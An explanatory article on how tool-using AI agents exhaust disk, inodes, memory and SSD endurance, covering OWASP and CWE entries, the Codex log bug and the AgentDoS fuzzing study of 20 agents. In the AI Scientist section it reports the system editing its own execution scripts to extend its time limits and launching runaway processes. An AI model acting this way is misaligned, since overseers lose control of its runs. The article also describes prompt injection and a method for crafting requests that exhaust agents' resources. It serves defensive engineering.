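# Unchecked file creation by AI agents as a denial-of-service risk: resource limits and sandboxing for tool-using models

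## How file writing by an AI agent can stop a service

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that carries out the actions the model chooses. Many agents can create files. For example, a research agent saves the papers it finds, and a coding agent writes source code and test results. If nothing limits the writing, these files can use up a machine's storage or memory until the agent's service stops working, often along with other services on the same machine. Engineers call this resource exhaustion. When it makes a system unavailable to its users, it is a denial of service, whether an attacker caused it or it happened by accident.

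Ordinary programs fill disks too, but the amount an agent will write is harder to predict. A programmer can estimate roughly how often a conventional application will save a file, whereas an agent's file writing depends on the text the model reads, much of which may come from strangers.

### From a request to the disk

Take an agent with a single tool, `download`, which accepts a web address and a file name. The program around the model, known as the harness, runs the tools, keeps the history of the conversation and writes the logs. A user asks the agent to collect recent reports on some subject, and the following happens:

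1. The harness sends the model the user's request, together with a description of the `download` tool.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in an address and a file name.
3. The harness reads the tool call, fetches the page and asks the operating system to create a file and write the data to it.
4. The operating system allocates space and reports success or an error.
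5. The harness adds that result to the history and calls the model again, which may return another tool call or a final answer.

None of these steps compares the size of the page with the free space on the disk. The model picks an address without information about how much data it will return, and its only information about the disk is what the harness puts into the history. A limit exists only if a programmer added one at step 3 or an administrator configured one at step 4.

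Excessive file writing can start in four places, and the most obvious is the user's request. A request to save every image on a large website, in every available size, looks ordinary but produces a very large amount of data. On a public service, the user doesn't own the disk, so an attacker can use up the operator's storage just by making requests like this.

The second source is text that the agent reads while working. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, document or message, and the model follows it as an instruction. *LLM04*, an entry in an early list of language-model risks by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a tool that encounters such text while gathering information for a harmless query and then requests many more pages. OWASP was concerned with the requests, but if the tool also saves what it fetches, each request leaves a file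 behind, and the user may never find out.

The model can also write too much without an attacker. It may produce a script whose loop never ends, or retry a failed download under a new file name each time. The last source is the harness, which keeps transcripts, error logs, caches and temporary copies. These grow even if the model has no file tools. Some disappear when a request or chat session ends, and others stay until somebody deletes them.

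### What runs out, and what fails with it

The most familiar limit is the number of bytes a volume can hold. A few very large downloads or a log that grows for months can reach it.

A volume can also run out of inodes, the file-system records that hold each file's owner, size and location. Even the smallest file needs one, and many file systems have a fixed number of them.

Writing files can also use up memory. A harness that loads a whole download into memory before saving it needs enough memory to hold the entire file. Some systems also keep their temporary directory in memory, so a program that writes there uses RAM even though it appears to be writing to disk. Solid-state drives also have limited write endurance, which is the total amount of data the manufacturer rates a drive to take before it may wear out. Deleting a file frees its bytes and its inode but does not restore the endurance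 used to write it.

On Linux, any program that tries to write to a full volume gets the error "No space left on device", even if a different program filled it. A database normally records each change in a log on disk before confirming it, so without room for the log it has to reject changes, and some databases shut down. Users can't upload files. The system's own logging may also stop, leaving the administrator without a record of the failure.

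The error doesn't necessarily stop the agent either. The harness passes it to the model as the result of a tool call, and the model may respond by trying another name or directory. Recovery can also be awkward because, on Linux, deleting a huge log frees no space until the program writing it closes the file.

Linux's ext file systems, including the widely used ext4, offer some protection. They reserve a percentage of blocks for the super-user (the administrator account), according to the manual page *mke2fs.conf(5)*, so programs running as the super-user can still write when ordinary programs hit the limit. The reserve doesn't help if the agent itself runs as the super-user. It also doesn't help when inodes run out, because it sets aside only data blocks.

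### A full disk with almost nothing on it

Inode exhaustion is less familiar than a disk full of data. When an administrator creates an ext4 file system, the formatting program sets the number of inodes in proportion to the volume's size. The sample defaults in *mke2fs.conf(5)* are one inode per 16,384 bytes, or one per 4,096 bytes for small file systems, and a default configuration file in Google's copy of the same software has the same values.

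A volume of 100 GB therefore gets 100,000,000,000 ÷ 16,384, or about 6.1 million inodes. An agent that creates 1,000 empty files a second uses them up in about one hour and 42 minutes, or sooner if the volume already holds files. *How To Increase Amount of Disk inodes in Linux*, from ma.ttias.be, gives a slightly lower figure of just under 6 million for a 100 GB partition because it allows for reserved space.

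Throughout those 102 minutes, the volume looks nearly empty. Space for the inodes was set aside when the volume was formatted, and empty files have no contents to store. Only the directory listing their names grows, and with short names it would reach a few hundred megabytes at most. If each file held a single byte, it would occupy a whole block, typically 4,096 bytes, and the inodes would run out with about a quarter of the disk in use. As a rule of thumb, inodes run out first when the average file takes up less than 16 KB.

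Whether an agent can create 1,000 files a second depends on its tools. If a tool creates one file per call and the agent makes one call a second, the same volume would last about ten weeks. A tool that runs shell commands removes that limit, because the model can write a short script in one call, and the script then creates files as fast as the machine allows, with no further calls to the model.

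Linux also reports "No space left on device" when a partition runs out of inodes, so the error message doesn't show which resource is exhausted. Mohammed Sadiq, a user of the GNU Guix operating system, kept getting this message on a 21 GiB partition while the usual command for checking disk space showed 7 GiB free. He found the cause only when he ran the variant of the command that counts inodes. No AI agent was involved, but Guix had used up the inodes by storing very many small files and links.

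An administrator can't add inodes to an existing ext4 volume without enlarging it. The remedy in Red Hat's *No free inodes left on Ext3/Ext4 filesystem* is to create a new file system with more inodes for the same space. The alternatives are to enlarge the volume or delete files, perhaps millions of them. XFS, by contrast, creates inodes as it needs them, so a flood of empty files reaches the limit on space instead.

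### Four kinds of defence

Operators have four standard ways to contain this risk. A quota is an enforced limit on the storage or number of files a user, directory or task may hold. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach and, if configured to, how many resources it can use. Least privilege means giving a program only the rights its task needs, such as a tool that writes to one folder instead of a full command line. Monitoring means measuring resource use as it happens, so a person or another program can step in before a resource runs out.

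A quota prevents an agent from using up the disk's inodes if it limits the number of files as well as bytes. A sandbox with no storage limit keeps the agent away from other users' files but still lets it fill the disk they share.

### Where the security catalogues put the risk

OWASP has published its list of the ten main risks in language-model applications since 2023, and developers use it as a checklist. Two entries are relevant to file writing: resource consumption and agents with too much power. OWASP has renamed the consumption entry, which fell in the ranking and then rose again. The entry on agents has risen in every edition.

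| Edition | Entry on consumption | Rank | Rank of "Excessive Agency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Model Denial of Service | 4 | 8 |
| 2025 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 |
| 2026 | Unbounded Consumption | 6 | 3 |

The first version, *LLM04*, was mostly about overloading the model. Most of its examples are attacks on the context window, the maximum length of text a model can handle at once. Besides the planted web page, OWASP included queries that pile up tasks in a queue, and it named AutoGPT, an early agent program, as a system where this could happen. Two of its recommendations would apply to file writing with little change: capping the resources that each request or step may use, and limiting the total number of actions a system takes in response to the model's output.

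OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* has a wider scope but does not mention disks or files. Its definition centres on "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one run of the model to produce output. It also includes "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill for a pay-per-use service, and the theft of a model through mass querying. It mentions memory and processor load, and its advice to prevent any single user or request from taking too many resources is broad enough to include storage. Much of the other advice does not limit file creation. The user quotas limit how many requests a person may send in a given time, but one request can lead to any number of files. The sandboxing restricts access to networks, internal services and programming interfaces, with no mention of how much the sandboxed program may store.

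OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output, whether the cause is injected text, the model's own error or something else. It lists loss of availability among the possible effects. OWASP traces the problem to tools with too many functions, permissions that are too broad, and too little human approval. In one of its examples, an application that needs to save output should have a tool that only writes files, because a tool that runs shell commands could also do almost anything else.

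That advice limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but not how much it can do. A tool that only writes files can still fill a disk, though in the inode example this would take weeks instead of two hours. OWASP also recommends rate limits, but warns that they and monitoring only reduce the damage rather than prevent the problem. With large files they may not even do that, since a single permitted download can be enough to fill the disk.

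For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its community vote against a record of real incidents. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, the record held 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and the vote still carried three-quarters of the weight in the ranking. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the full ranking, with Excessive Agency third and Unbounded Consumption sixth. OWASP's announcement (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who also ranks Excessive Agency third and calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly.

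OWASP's newer text on consumption focuses more on money. According to Invicti, OWASP now stresses that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost, and it calls for spending caps and "circuit breakers" that cut off an agent. The script that creates six million empty files would not trigger a spending cap, because the model writes it once, for a trivial sum, and the rest of the work happens outside the model. It would trigger a circuit breaker only if somebody had set the breaker to count files or bytes.

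The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), an older and more general catalogue, covers this missing limit. It is a numbered list of the kinds of flaw that occur in software and hardware, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Public records of flaws in particular products have their own CVE numbers and often cite the relevant CWE class. The broadest class that applies to the missing limit is CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption. The description reproduced in Backslash Security's *Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* lists file system storage as a limited resource, along with memory, database connections and processor time. Exhausting these resources usually causes denial of service, but MITRE also warns that a program short of resources may "fail open", meaning that a protection stops working and lets through what it should block.

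Within that class, MITRE's *CWE-770* describes software that allocates resources for someone without limiting their size or number. One of its examples closely resembles the `download` tool. A server accepts a file name and then a stream of data, checks the name, and writes to the local disk until the data stops coming. Because nothing limits the file's size, one client can fill the disk and shut out the others. MITRE recommends operating-system quotas and per-user limits, and tells designers to specify what the software should do when it reaches a limit. Per-user limits matter for a shared agent service because a single overall limit would protect the machine but still let one user consume the whole allowance.

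According to MITRE, such flaws survive review partly because automated source code analysis tools have limited success in recognising unlimited allocation. Human reviewers may also not look for it when they care more about attacks that run hostile code.

Files the harness leaves behind fall under a third class, CWE-459. MITRE's *Incomplete Cleanup* defines it as a failure to remove temporary or supporting resources after use, and CVE Find's *CWE-459 Detail* (2006) notes that accumulated temporary files can cause a denial of service. A download tool can both lack a size limit and fail to clean up, and each flaw needs its own fix. A size limit stops a single enormous file, but ten thousand files within the limit can still accumulate. Deleting all files at the end of each request prevents this buildup, but a download can still fill the disk before the request ends.

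## Drives filled and worn out without an attacker: The AI Scientist and OpenAI Codex

The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning research without human help, provided an early example of accidental disk filling in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a language model generates an idea, edits a small starter program to test it, runs the experiment and writes a paper about the result. The model makes its edits through Aider, an open-source coding assistant. When an experiment crashes or takes too long, the harness passes the error back to Aider, which can change the code and try again up to four times. No person has to approve the code before it runs.

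### A terabyte of checkpoints

In one run, The AI Scientist changed an experiment so that it saved a checkpoint after every update step, and the files took up nearly a terabyte. The experiments train small neural networks. An update step is one adjustment of a network's parameters, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the network, which researchers keep to resume an interrupted run or examine an earlier stage of training. Programmers usually save a checkpoint every few hundred or few thousand steps, and often delete the older ones.

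It doesn't take much to get from there to a terabyte. Suppose each checkpoint takes 100 MB, which is about right for a network of eight million parameters if the file also stores the two running averages that a common training method keeps for each parameter. Over 10,000 update steps, that gives:

100 MB × 10,000 = 1,000,000 MB = 1 TB

With one checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the same run would leave ten files totaling 1 GB. The two programs might differ in a single line, and they would train the same network and report the same results. Neither testing whether the code works nor searching it for anything malicious would reveal the problem.

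A time limit might not stop it either. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on The AI Scientist, reports a limit of 7,200 seconds (two hours) per experiment for the version that starts from human-written templates. An ordinary solid-state drive can write a terabyte in that time, at an average of 139 MB per second.

In another run, the model wrote code that launched the program again from inside the experiment. The number of Python processes grew out of control until somebody intervened. A storage quota would have had no effect, because extra processes use memory and processor time but hardly any disk space. Only a limit on the number of processes would have contained them.

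When some experiments ran past the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells these incidents, reproduces changes that the system made to its own execution scripts. An agent could also raise a storage limit that is set in a file it can edit, so the limit has to be somewhere the agent has no permission to change, such as the operating system's quota settings.

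Lu and colleagues wrote that their code had "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommended that anyone running it use strict sandboxing, including containers, storage limits, and no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search service for academic papers. In *AI Finds A Way*, the team instead recalls running the code in a "controlled sandbox" with time limits. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a sandbox doesn't necessarily limit storage, and a run that wrote nearly a terabyte can't have had a tight storage limit.

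It is less clear whether later versions adopted the storage limit. For the template-based version, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* lists four settings for running experiments: at most five experiments, four further attempts after an error, 7,200 seconds per experiment and 600 seconds for plotting. None of these limits storage, although an operator could add a quota from outside. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes a different system, whose agents run studies with human participants. It reports that the system continuously monitors the storage its code uses and enforces a hard limit. The system's coding agent may adjust the time limit, but only up to a fixed ceiling.

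Loose restrictions also had some benefits. Lu and colleagues forgot to create the output directory for one set of experiments, and the agent found and fixed the mistake in every successful run that produced a paper. A sandbox that prevented the agent from creating directories would have blocked this repair, but a cap on total storage would have allowed it and still stopped the terabyte of checkpoints.

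### A log that wrote 37 terabytes

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a less visible problem in 2026. Its harness, which kept a diagnostic log, wrote excessively to disk regardless of which files the model chose to create. OpenAI says the command-line version, Codex CLI, runs locally on the user's computer, and some developers leave it running for days.

On June 14, Rui Fan, a developer of the data-processing software Apache Flink, reported the problem on the code-hosting site GitHub under the username 1996fanrui. The report, *Codex SQLite feedback logs can write ~640 TB/year*, described a computer whose main drive had taken about 37 TB of writes in the 21 days the computer had been on.

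The log was an SQLite database, which keeps its data in a single main file. By default, Codex saved messages at every level from serious errors down to TRACE, which covers nearly everything the program does. Rust programs like Codex commonly let users reduce logging through a setting called `RUST_LOG`, but that setting had no effect on this database.

*The 640 TB Bug* (Vaughan, 2026) breaks down the contents of the 1.2 GB database in Fan's report. The largest part, 527 MB, was raw network messages, including the model's full responses. Another 262 MB duplicated events that Codex had already passed to a monitoring library, and 97 MB came from the internal workings of other libraries. Codex also logged incidental file openings, and little of all this would help an ordinary user.

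### Why the file stayed small

OpenAI had foreseen that the log might grow too large. Its *Commit graph* (2026), a record of changes to the code, lists a March 6 change, labeled there as a temporary solution, that limits the number of rows per log to "avoid DB explosion". In another change, OpenAI capped each conversation thread's log at 10 MiB.

The caps kept Fan's database at about 1.2 GB, with 681,774 rows, but Codex kept adding new rows and deleting old ones to make room for them. In one 15-second sample it inserted 36,211 rows, or about 2,400 a second, fast enough to replace the whole database in under five minutes. The row numbers, which SQLite assigns in sequence, had passed 5.5 billion, about 8,000 times the number of rows still in the file.

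Each of those rows had been written to the drive, and deleting it caused more writes. Engineers call it write amplification when a drive writes more data than a program set out to store. Codex's writes were amplified twice, first in the database and then inside the drive.

SQLite stores data in fixed-size pages, usually of 4,096 bytes, and rewrites a whole page even if only one row on it changes. In the mode that Codex used, when a row is added, SQLite first appends the changed page to a separate file, the write-ahead log, and later copies it into the main database. Deleting the row repeats both writes. A row that exists for five minutes can therefore cause four page writes, plus more for the indexes that speed up searches. The actual number is often lower because many rows share a page and SQLite can copy their changes together.

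Fan's figures suggest that this first amplification was about fivefold. The 681,774 rows took up 1.2 GB, or about 1.8 KB each, so 2,400 new rows a second amount to about 4 MB of log data per second. The drive took an average of 20 MB per second over the 21 days. The estimate is loose because the 15 seconds may not have been typical and other programs were also writing to the drive.

The second amplification comes from how flash memory works. A solid-state drive can't overwrite a page of flash in place. It must first copy any data still in use elsewhere in the page's block, then erase the whole block. According to *The 640 TB Silent Killer* (Vaughan, 2026), a page typically holds 4 to 16 KB and a block 256 KB to 4 MB, and the drive commonly writes two to ten times as much data as the computer sends it. Vaughan thinks Codex was near the top of that range, which would mean several petabytes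 written to the memory cells in a year, but gives no measurement from an affected drive.

The caps also made the problem harder to notice. Without them, 4 MB of new rows per second would have added roughly 370 GB a day and filled an empty 1 TB drive in less than three days. That would have been worse for the user in the short run, but the user would have noticed it. With the caps, anyone who checked the file's size or the free space saw nothing unusual.

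A cap on stored size would have stopped The AI Scientist's checkpoints, because every new file added to the total, but it could not stop the Codex log, which stayed the same size however much Codex wrote. The same would be true of the checkpoint example if each file replaced the last one under the same name. The disk would never hold much more than 100 MB, but the drive would still write a full terabyte. Preventing this wear requires a limit on how fast a program writes, or on how much it writes over a longer period. Apple's *Reducing disk writes* describes a check on the amount written over a longer period, in which the operating system generates a report for the developer when an app's writes pass a threshold within 24 hours.

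### How quickly a drive would wear out

Many consumer drives with 1 TB of capacity have a rated write endurance of 600 TB. Set against Fan's measurement, this gives the figures that made the bug well known:

- 37 TB ÷ 21 days ≈ 1.76 TB a day
- 1.76 TB × 365 days ≈ 640 TB a year
- 600 TB ÷ 1.76 TB a day ≈ 340 days

Manufacturers state the rating as the amount of data the computer sends to the drive, and the usual NVMe counter of data written measures the same thing. The comparison therefore needs no further adjustment for write amplification inside the drive, because the rating already accounts for it under a typical workload.

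The yearly figure is extrapolated from three weeks on one machine that ran Codex around the clock. The 37 TB includes everything written to the drive, but Tutorial of Life (2026) reports that checks on individual processes and files showed the Codex log to be the main continuous source. Other users' reports suggest that Fan's case was extreme but not isolated. An April report measured 5 to 16 MiB per second while Codex was receiving responses, and a later one found sustained writes of 11 MB per second, compared with Fan's average of 20 MB per second.

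Some reported figures are much lower. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex桌面端被曝月消耗150GB流量和5TB硬盘写入量* (2026) describes a Mac user who left the Codex desktop app open in the background and saw 4.8 TB of writes in a month. To compare several of these cases, the table converts each to a yearly rate and assumes the same 600 TB rating for every drive.

| Case | Written per year | Time to reach 600 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Fan's machine, running all day | 640 TB | 340 days |
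| The same rate for 8 hours a day | 213 TB | 2.8 years |
| Fan's rate cut by 85%, running all day | 96 TB | 6.3 years |
| Mac with the desktop app in the background | 58 TB | 10 years |

A drive can keep working after it reaches its rating. *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* (2026) points out that 600 TB is a warranty figure and that many drives last several times longer. According to the article, no drive was publicly known to have failed because of the bug as of late June. The risk is more serious for laptops whose drive is soldered to the main circuit board, such as MacBooks, because the owner can't replace just the drive.

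### Two months of reports and a partial fix

The April 10 report included most of the technical evidence. It showed the constant writes and explained that `RUST_LOG` didn't reduce them. Over the next two months, other users reported a rapidly growing log, a disk that was busy 100% of the time, and heavy writing to a very small database. *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* attributes the slow response to the problem not seeming urgent, because the file was stable and the disk had free space. Fan's report changed this by giving the total written and comparing it with a drive's rating. It reached the front page of Hacker News on June 22, and OpenAI merged the first fixes the same day.

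The file did not stay stable for every user, however. One reported growth of about 0.75 GB a day, and another had a 27 GB log that shrank to 73 MB after a clean-up command. In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that the log kept filling the disk and had written a script that cleared the write-ahead log and shut down Codex to release the space. The row limit applied to the database, but the write-ahead log beside it could apparently grow much larger.

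OpenAI made three changes on June 22 and 23. Version 0.142.0 stopped logging every network message and filtered out the noisiest sources, and version 0.143.0 was to stop saving the duplicate monitoring events. Log writes reportedly fell by about 85%. Vaughan credits all three changes, while ITHome's *Mac用户称OpenAI Codex导致电脑卡顿，关闭应用后也无法恢复* (2026) credits the first two and says the figure came from the user who reported the problem. Because that user tested before the third change was widely available, and on their own setup, the result may not hold for other machines.

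The two main workarounds for users who couldn't upgrade were to redirect the log to a temporary directory in memory or to add a database rule that discarded every new row. Redirecting the log uses RAM, which is reasonable for a 1.2 GB log but unwise for a 27 GB one.

Some problems remained after the fixes. A report on June 23 showed the Windows desktop app still writing heavily. According to ITHome, a MacBook Air owner filed another report two days after OpenAI closed Fan's. The laptop was still writing about 207 MB a minute, or nearly 300 GB a day, while Codex was mostly idle, and one Codex cache folder had grown to 12 GB. Codex also had no official setting to turn off the log. Vaughan (2026) observes in *Beyond Token Budgets* that version 0.142.2 let users set a budget for tokens, the units of text that a model processes, but had no built-in controls for the other six kinds of resource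 he lists.

Codex's sandbox and permission settings could not have prevented any of this, because they restrict which files the agent's commands can reach, and the harness writes its log regardless of them. Safety tests have had a similar gap. Vaughan notes in *The 640 TB Bug* that SABER, a set of 716 safety tasks for coding agents, covers eight kinds of violation, including data destruction and unauthorised access, but not exhausting the host machine's hardware.

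### Crash reports without a limit

The Codex desktop app also had a bug that kept adding crash reports to a folder, each as a pair of files, as Jolg42 reported in *Codex Desktop continuously generates Crashpad pending dumps, growing without any limit*. In one day the folder grew to 4.9 GB and 54,504 files, or about one new pair every three seconds.

Unlike the log, this bug would fill a drive long before wearing it out. At 4.9 GB a day, it would take more than 300 years to reach a 600 TB endurance rating, ignoring write amplification. But nothing deleted the files, so they would fill 100 GB of free space in about 20 days. A limit on the folder's size would have prevented this. The files averaged about 90 KB each, so even a Linux volume with the usual ext4 settings would run out of space long before it ran out of inodes.

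### Build files from parallel agents

An agent can also fill a disk by doing its job normally, if each task leaves files behind. In skarol.dev's *Where did my disk go?* (October 2026), an iOS developer describes running two or three coding agents at once on an app of about 300,000 lines. Each agent has its own worktree, a separate working copy of the project, so the agents don't overwrite each other's changes. Each also builds the app and tests it on its own simulated phones.

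The separation protects the agents from one another but multiplies the storage they need. In this project, a built worktree took 25 to 30 GB, a simulated phone about 3 GB, and every test run left another 6 to 7 GB. The agents' build-and-test tool kept a full copy of the test files from each run, stored where the normal clean-up command in Xcode, Apple's development software, didn't remove it. One afternoon of tests left 96 GB there, equivalent to about 15 runs, and filled the disk twice. The developer also found 65 build folders left behind by deleted worktrees.

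The lack of disk space was hard to recognise from the errors. The first error came from the linker, the program that joins compiled pieces of code into an app. Then the compiler reported that a file "has been modified since the module file" was built. That sounds like a problem with the source code, but it came from a cache that the full disk had left half-written. Another build printed 23 lines about incomplete targets before ending with the actual cause, "database or disk is full". Some messages did include "No space left on device", but deep in a long log.

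The developer now checks free space first when a build fails for no apparent reason, and reads the last error before the others. To keep files from accumulating, she has the agents reuse one build folder per worktree, and has an agent delete everything belonging to a worktree once its changes are merged. That agent asks before removing leftovers from older worktrees, because matching those folders to deleted projects takes some guesswork.

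A storage quota for each worktree would keep one agent from using up the space the others need, but an agent that reached its quota could still get the same confusing errors. These errors matter more when an agent has to interpret them without help. If it mistakes the damaged cache for a fault in the code, it may start editing correct code or rebuild the app from scratch, which in this project needs up to 30 GB that the disk doesn't have.

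## The AgentDoS study: 20 open-source agents tested for resource exhaustion

Luo, Dai and colleagues, based mainly at Fudan University, searched in advance for problems like the runaway writing of The AI Scientist and Codex, which people had discovered only after it happened. Their 2026 USENIX Security paper, *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, describes a testing tool called AgentDoS, which they built and ran on 20 popular open-source agents. It found a total of 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the agents. These flaws let a user exhaust an agent's memory or disk until the agent stopped responding.

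The attacker in this study is an ordinary user with no special access who types requests into the agent's web interface. The study assumes that the developers are honest and that nobody has tampered with the machine.

### Three resource lifetimes

Luo and colleagues read the source code and documentation of the 20 agents to find out when each one releases the memory and disk space it uses. They distinguish three lifetimes for these resources, which require different attacks.

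| Lifetime | When the agent releases the resource | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | After one request | Use up everything in a single huge request |
| Long-lived | At the end of the chat session | Take many turns in the same session |
| Full-lifecycle | Never | Make repeated requests over many sessions |

A web page that an agent holds in memory while summarising it is short-lived. The conversation history is usually long-lived, because it is part of the model's input for the next turn. A downloaded file that nobody deletes is a full-lifecycle resource. If an attacker adds more files days later, the earlier ones are still taking up disk space.

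A resource's lifetime also determines which limit works. A cap on the size of each request protects short-lived resources, but if the agent keeps what it stores, an attacker can get around the cap with many small requests. A cap on the number of turns protects the conversation history, which resets each session, unless the attacker can keep many sessions open at once. Storage that the agent never frees needs a limit on its total size or regular deletion.

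Developers tend to keep most of an agent's files because the agent decides for itself what it will use in later steps, so they can't easily predict which files it has finished with. The team spent about 12 hours reviewing 148 storage operations in the five best-known agents to find out what the stored data was for. Of the operations that stored data for a session, 27.4% kept the conversation for the model, 35.9% recorded things like which tools had run, and 36.7% set up the session. Of those that stored data permanently, 37.9% belonged to tools that download files, and the other 62.1% served the developers' own purposes, such as logging.

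The last figure is based on only 29 operations, but it is consistent with the Codex case, where the harness's log caused the damage. Removing the download tools from these agents would leave most of the operations that store data permanently.

### A download tool that never deletes

Luo and colleagues describe in detail a flaw in an agent that downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. Its harness refuses further requests after about ten turns in a session and gives the download function a 30-second timeout. It saves each downloaded file in a folder belonging to the session. When the user opens a new session, Python frees the memory that held the old conversation, but nothing deletes the old session's files.

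According to the paper, the timeout holds each download to about 300 MB. An attacker can therefore request one such file, open a new session and request it again:

10,000 MB ÷ 300 MB ≈ 33.3

Even an empty 10 GB disk is full by the 34th session. An attacker who used all the turns in each session would need only four sessions, but would have to give the files different names, because a second file with the same name in the same folder overwrites the first. The limit on turns barely slows the attacker, because starting a new chat resets it.

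The 300 MB figure assumes a connection of about 10 MB per second and a timeout that stops the transfer after 30 seconds. The second assumption is wrong for the code in the paper, which uses Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages. The timeout in Requests limits how long the program waits without receiving any data, and the library's *Quickstart* warns that it "is not a time limit on the entire response download". As long as the server sends some data every 30 seconds, the download can continue indefinitely. At 10 MB per second, it would reach 10 GB in under 17 minutes.

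A single request could therefore be enough to stop this agent, possibly by exhausting memory rather than disk space. The code in the paper, a simplified version of the agent's own, collects the whole response in memory before it opens a file. On a machine with 4 GB of memory, a very large download would exhaust the memory before anything was written to disk. Filling the disk might take an attacker many sessions.

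The "total" timeout in urllib3, the lower-level library that Requests relies on, may have the same weakness. According to a note in urllib3's source code, reproduced on Furo's documentation site, this timeout also measures the time between reads rather than the time for the complete response.

An effective limit on download size has to count bytes. The Requests documentation shows how to save a download in small pieces, and a program that does this can add up their sizes and stop at a maximum. It should count bytes after decompression, because Requests automatically unpacks compressed responses and a small transfer can become a large file.

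### How AgentDoS finds the flaws

AgentDoS is a fuzzer, a program that tests software by feeding it large numbers of inputs and watching for failures. To exhaust an agent's disk, an input must be a sentence the model can interpret, lead the model to call the right tool, and cause that tool to store a lot of data. Conventional fuzzers often change their inputs at random, for example by flipping single bits, which works for file formats and network messages but mostly introduces typos into a request to download a file.

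AgentDoS therefore uses a language model to write the inputs. It works as follows:

1. It searches the agent's source code, without running it, for operations that can use up memory or disk space. These include adding items to lists, fetching web pages, parsing HTML and writing to files.
2. It works out the lifetime of the data at each operation. If later code in the same request deletes the file, the file is short-lived. If the code that closes a session deletes it, it is long-lived, and if neither does, it is full-lifecycle. For data in memory, AgentDoS checks in a similar way whether the program keeps a reference to it. People run the agent to settle cases that the code leaves unclear.
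3. It discards operations that a user's input can't influence and those with an explicit size limit.
4. For each remaining operation, it gives a language model the names of the functions that lead there and the agent's own instructions to its model, which describe the available tools. The language model drafts a request that should make the agent use the right tool.
5. It sends the request to the agent and scores the result for functional fit and for the resources consumed.
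6. It picks the request with the best score and has the model rewrite it. Until a request reaches the chosen operation, the rewriting aims at getting the agent to use the right tool. After that, it aims at making the tool consume more.
7. It repeats steps 5 and 6 until the agent stops responding while carrying out the operation, or until the time runs out.

The lifetime found in step 2 determines how AgentDoS sends its requests. For long-lived resources, it stays in one session so that data can pile up. For the other two lifetimes, it opens a new session each time. The researchers set up a server for the agents to download from, with ten files of about 30 GB, a hundred files of about 100 MB, and two 100 MB documents with about 15 million levels of nesting, which take far more memory to parse than their size suggests.

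The resource score is the share of the machine's memory or disk that a request uses, as a percentage. Let S be the amount in use before the request, P the peak during it, E the amount still in use afterwards, and T the machine's total. For short-lived resources, the score is:

R = 100 × (P − S) ÷ T

For long-lived and full-lifecycle resources, it is:

R = 100 × (E − S) ÷ T

Suppose a request makes an agent write 3 GB of temporary files to a 10 GB disk and then delete all but 300 MB. If AgentDoS is testing for a short-lived spike in disk use, the score is 30, because usage peaked at 3 GB above the starting point. If it is testing for data that accumulates, only the remaining 300 MB count, and the score is 3.

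The score for functional fit, F, has two parts. One is 1 ÷ x, where x is the number of steps in the program's control flow that still separated the run from the chosen operation at its closest point. The other is a mark out of 15 from a language model, which judges whether the request is clear, concise and relevant to the tool. AgentDoS combines the scores and subtracts N, the number of times it has already picked the request:

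Total = 0.5 × F + 0.5 × R − N

Subtracting N keeps the search from getting stuck on one promising request. With these weights, functional fit can contribute about 8 points and resource use up to 50. Early on, when no request consumes much, the best-fitting ones score highest. A request that takes up a fifth of the disk gets 10 points for that alone, so it outranks any request that only fits well.

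### Thirty-six flaws in sixteen agents

The researchers picked agents by popularity on GitHub, keeping those that were under active development in 2025 and ran as web services. Seventeen of the 20 had more than 10,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or "like". Both AgentDoS and the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as their model. Each agent ran with its default settings in a Docker container, on the minimum hardware its developers specified. Agents with no specified minimum got 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space.

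AgentDoS identified 2,025 operations worth testing, of which 77.3% handled short-lived resources, 14.1% long-lived and 8.6% full-lifecycle. In a manual check of a 5% sample, the assigned lifetime was correct in 95.2% of cases. The totals below come from the paper's appendix, which lists the resource and lifetime for each of the 36 confirmed flaws.

| Lifetime | Operations tested | Disk flaws | Memory flaws | Share of operations with a flaw |
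|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 1,566 | 6 | 11 | 1.1% |
| Long-lived | 286 | 0 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Full-lifecycle | 173 | 14 | 0 | 8.1% |
| All | 2,025 | 20 | 16 | 1.8% |

Operations that store data permanently were about seven times as likely to have a flaw as those whose data disappears after the request. The six disk flaws involving short-lived data were all in AutoGPT, whose developers have since limited file sizes and begun deleting each run's files. The other 14 disk flaws, across seven agents, all involved data that the agent never deleted. A developer with little time could therefore start by listing every place where the agent writes a file and checking that something deletes it.

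Two of the memory flaws let stored data build up unnoticed. One agent fetched every URL in a request and kept all the pages in a list until it had finished. It didn't check for repeats, so a user could make it load the same large page a thousand times. Another agent added the result of every database query to a history in memory. By default it sent none of this history to the model, so the conversation never reached the model's context limit, which might otherwise have ended it.

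That maximum did protect at least one of the other operations the researchers examined. This protection is accidental, and a developer who switched to a model that accepts longer texts would weaken it without changing the storage code.

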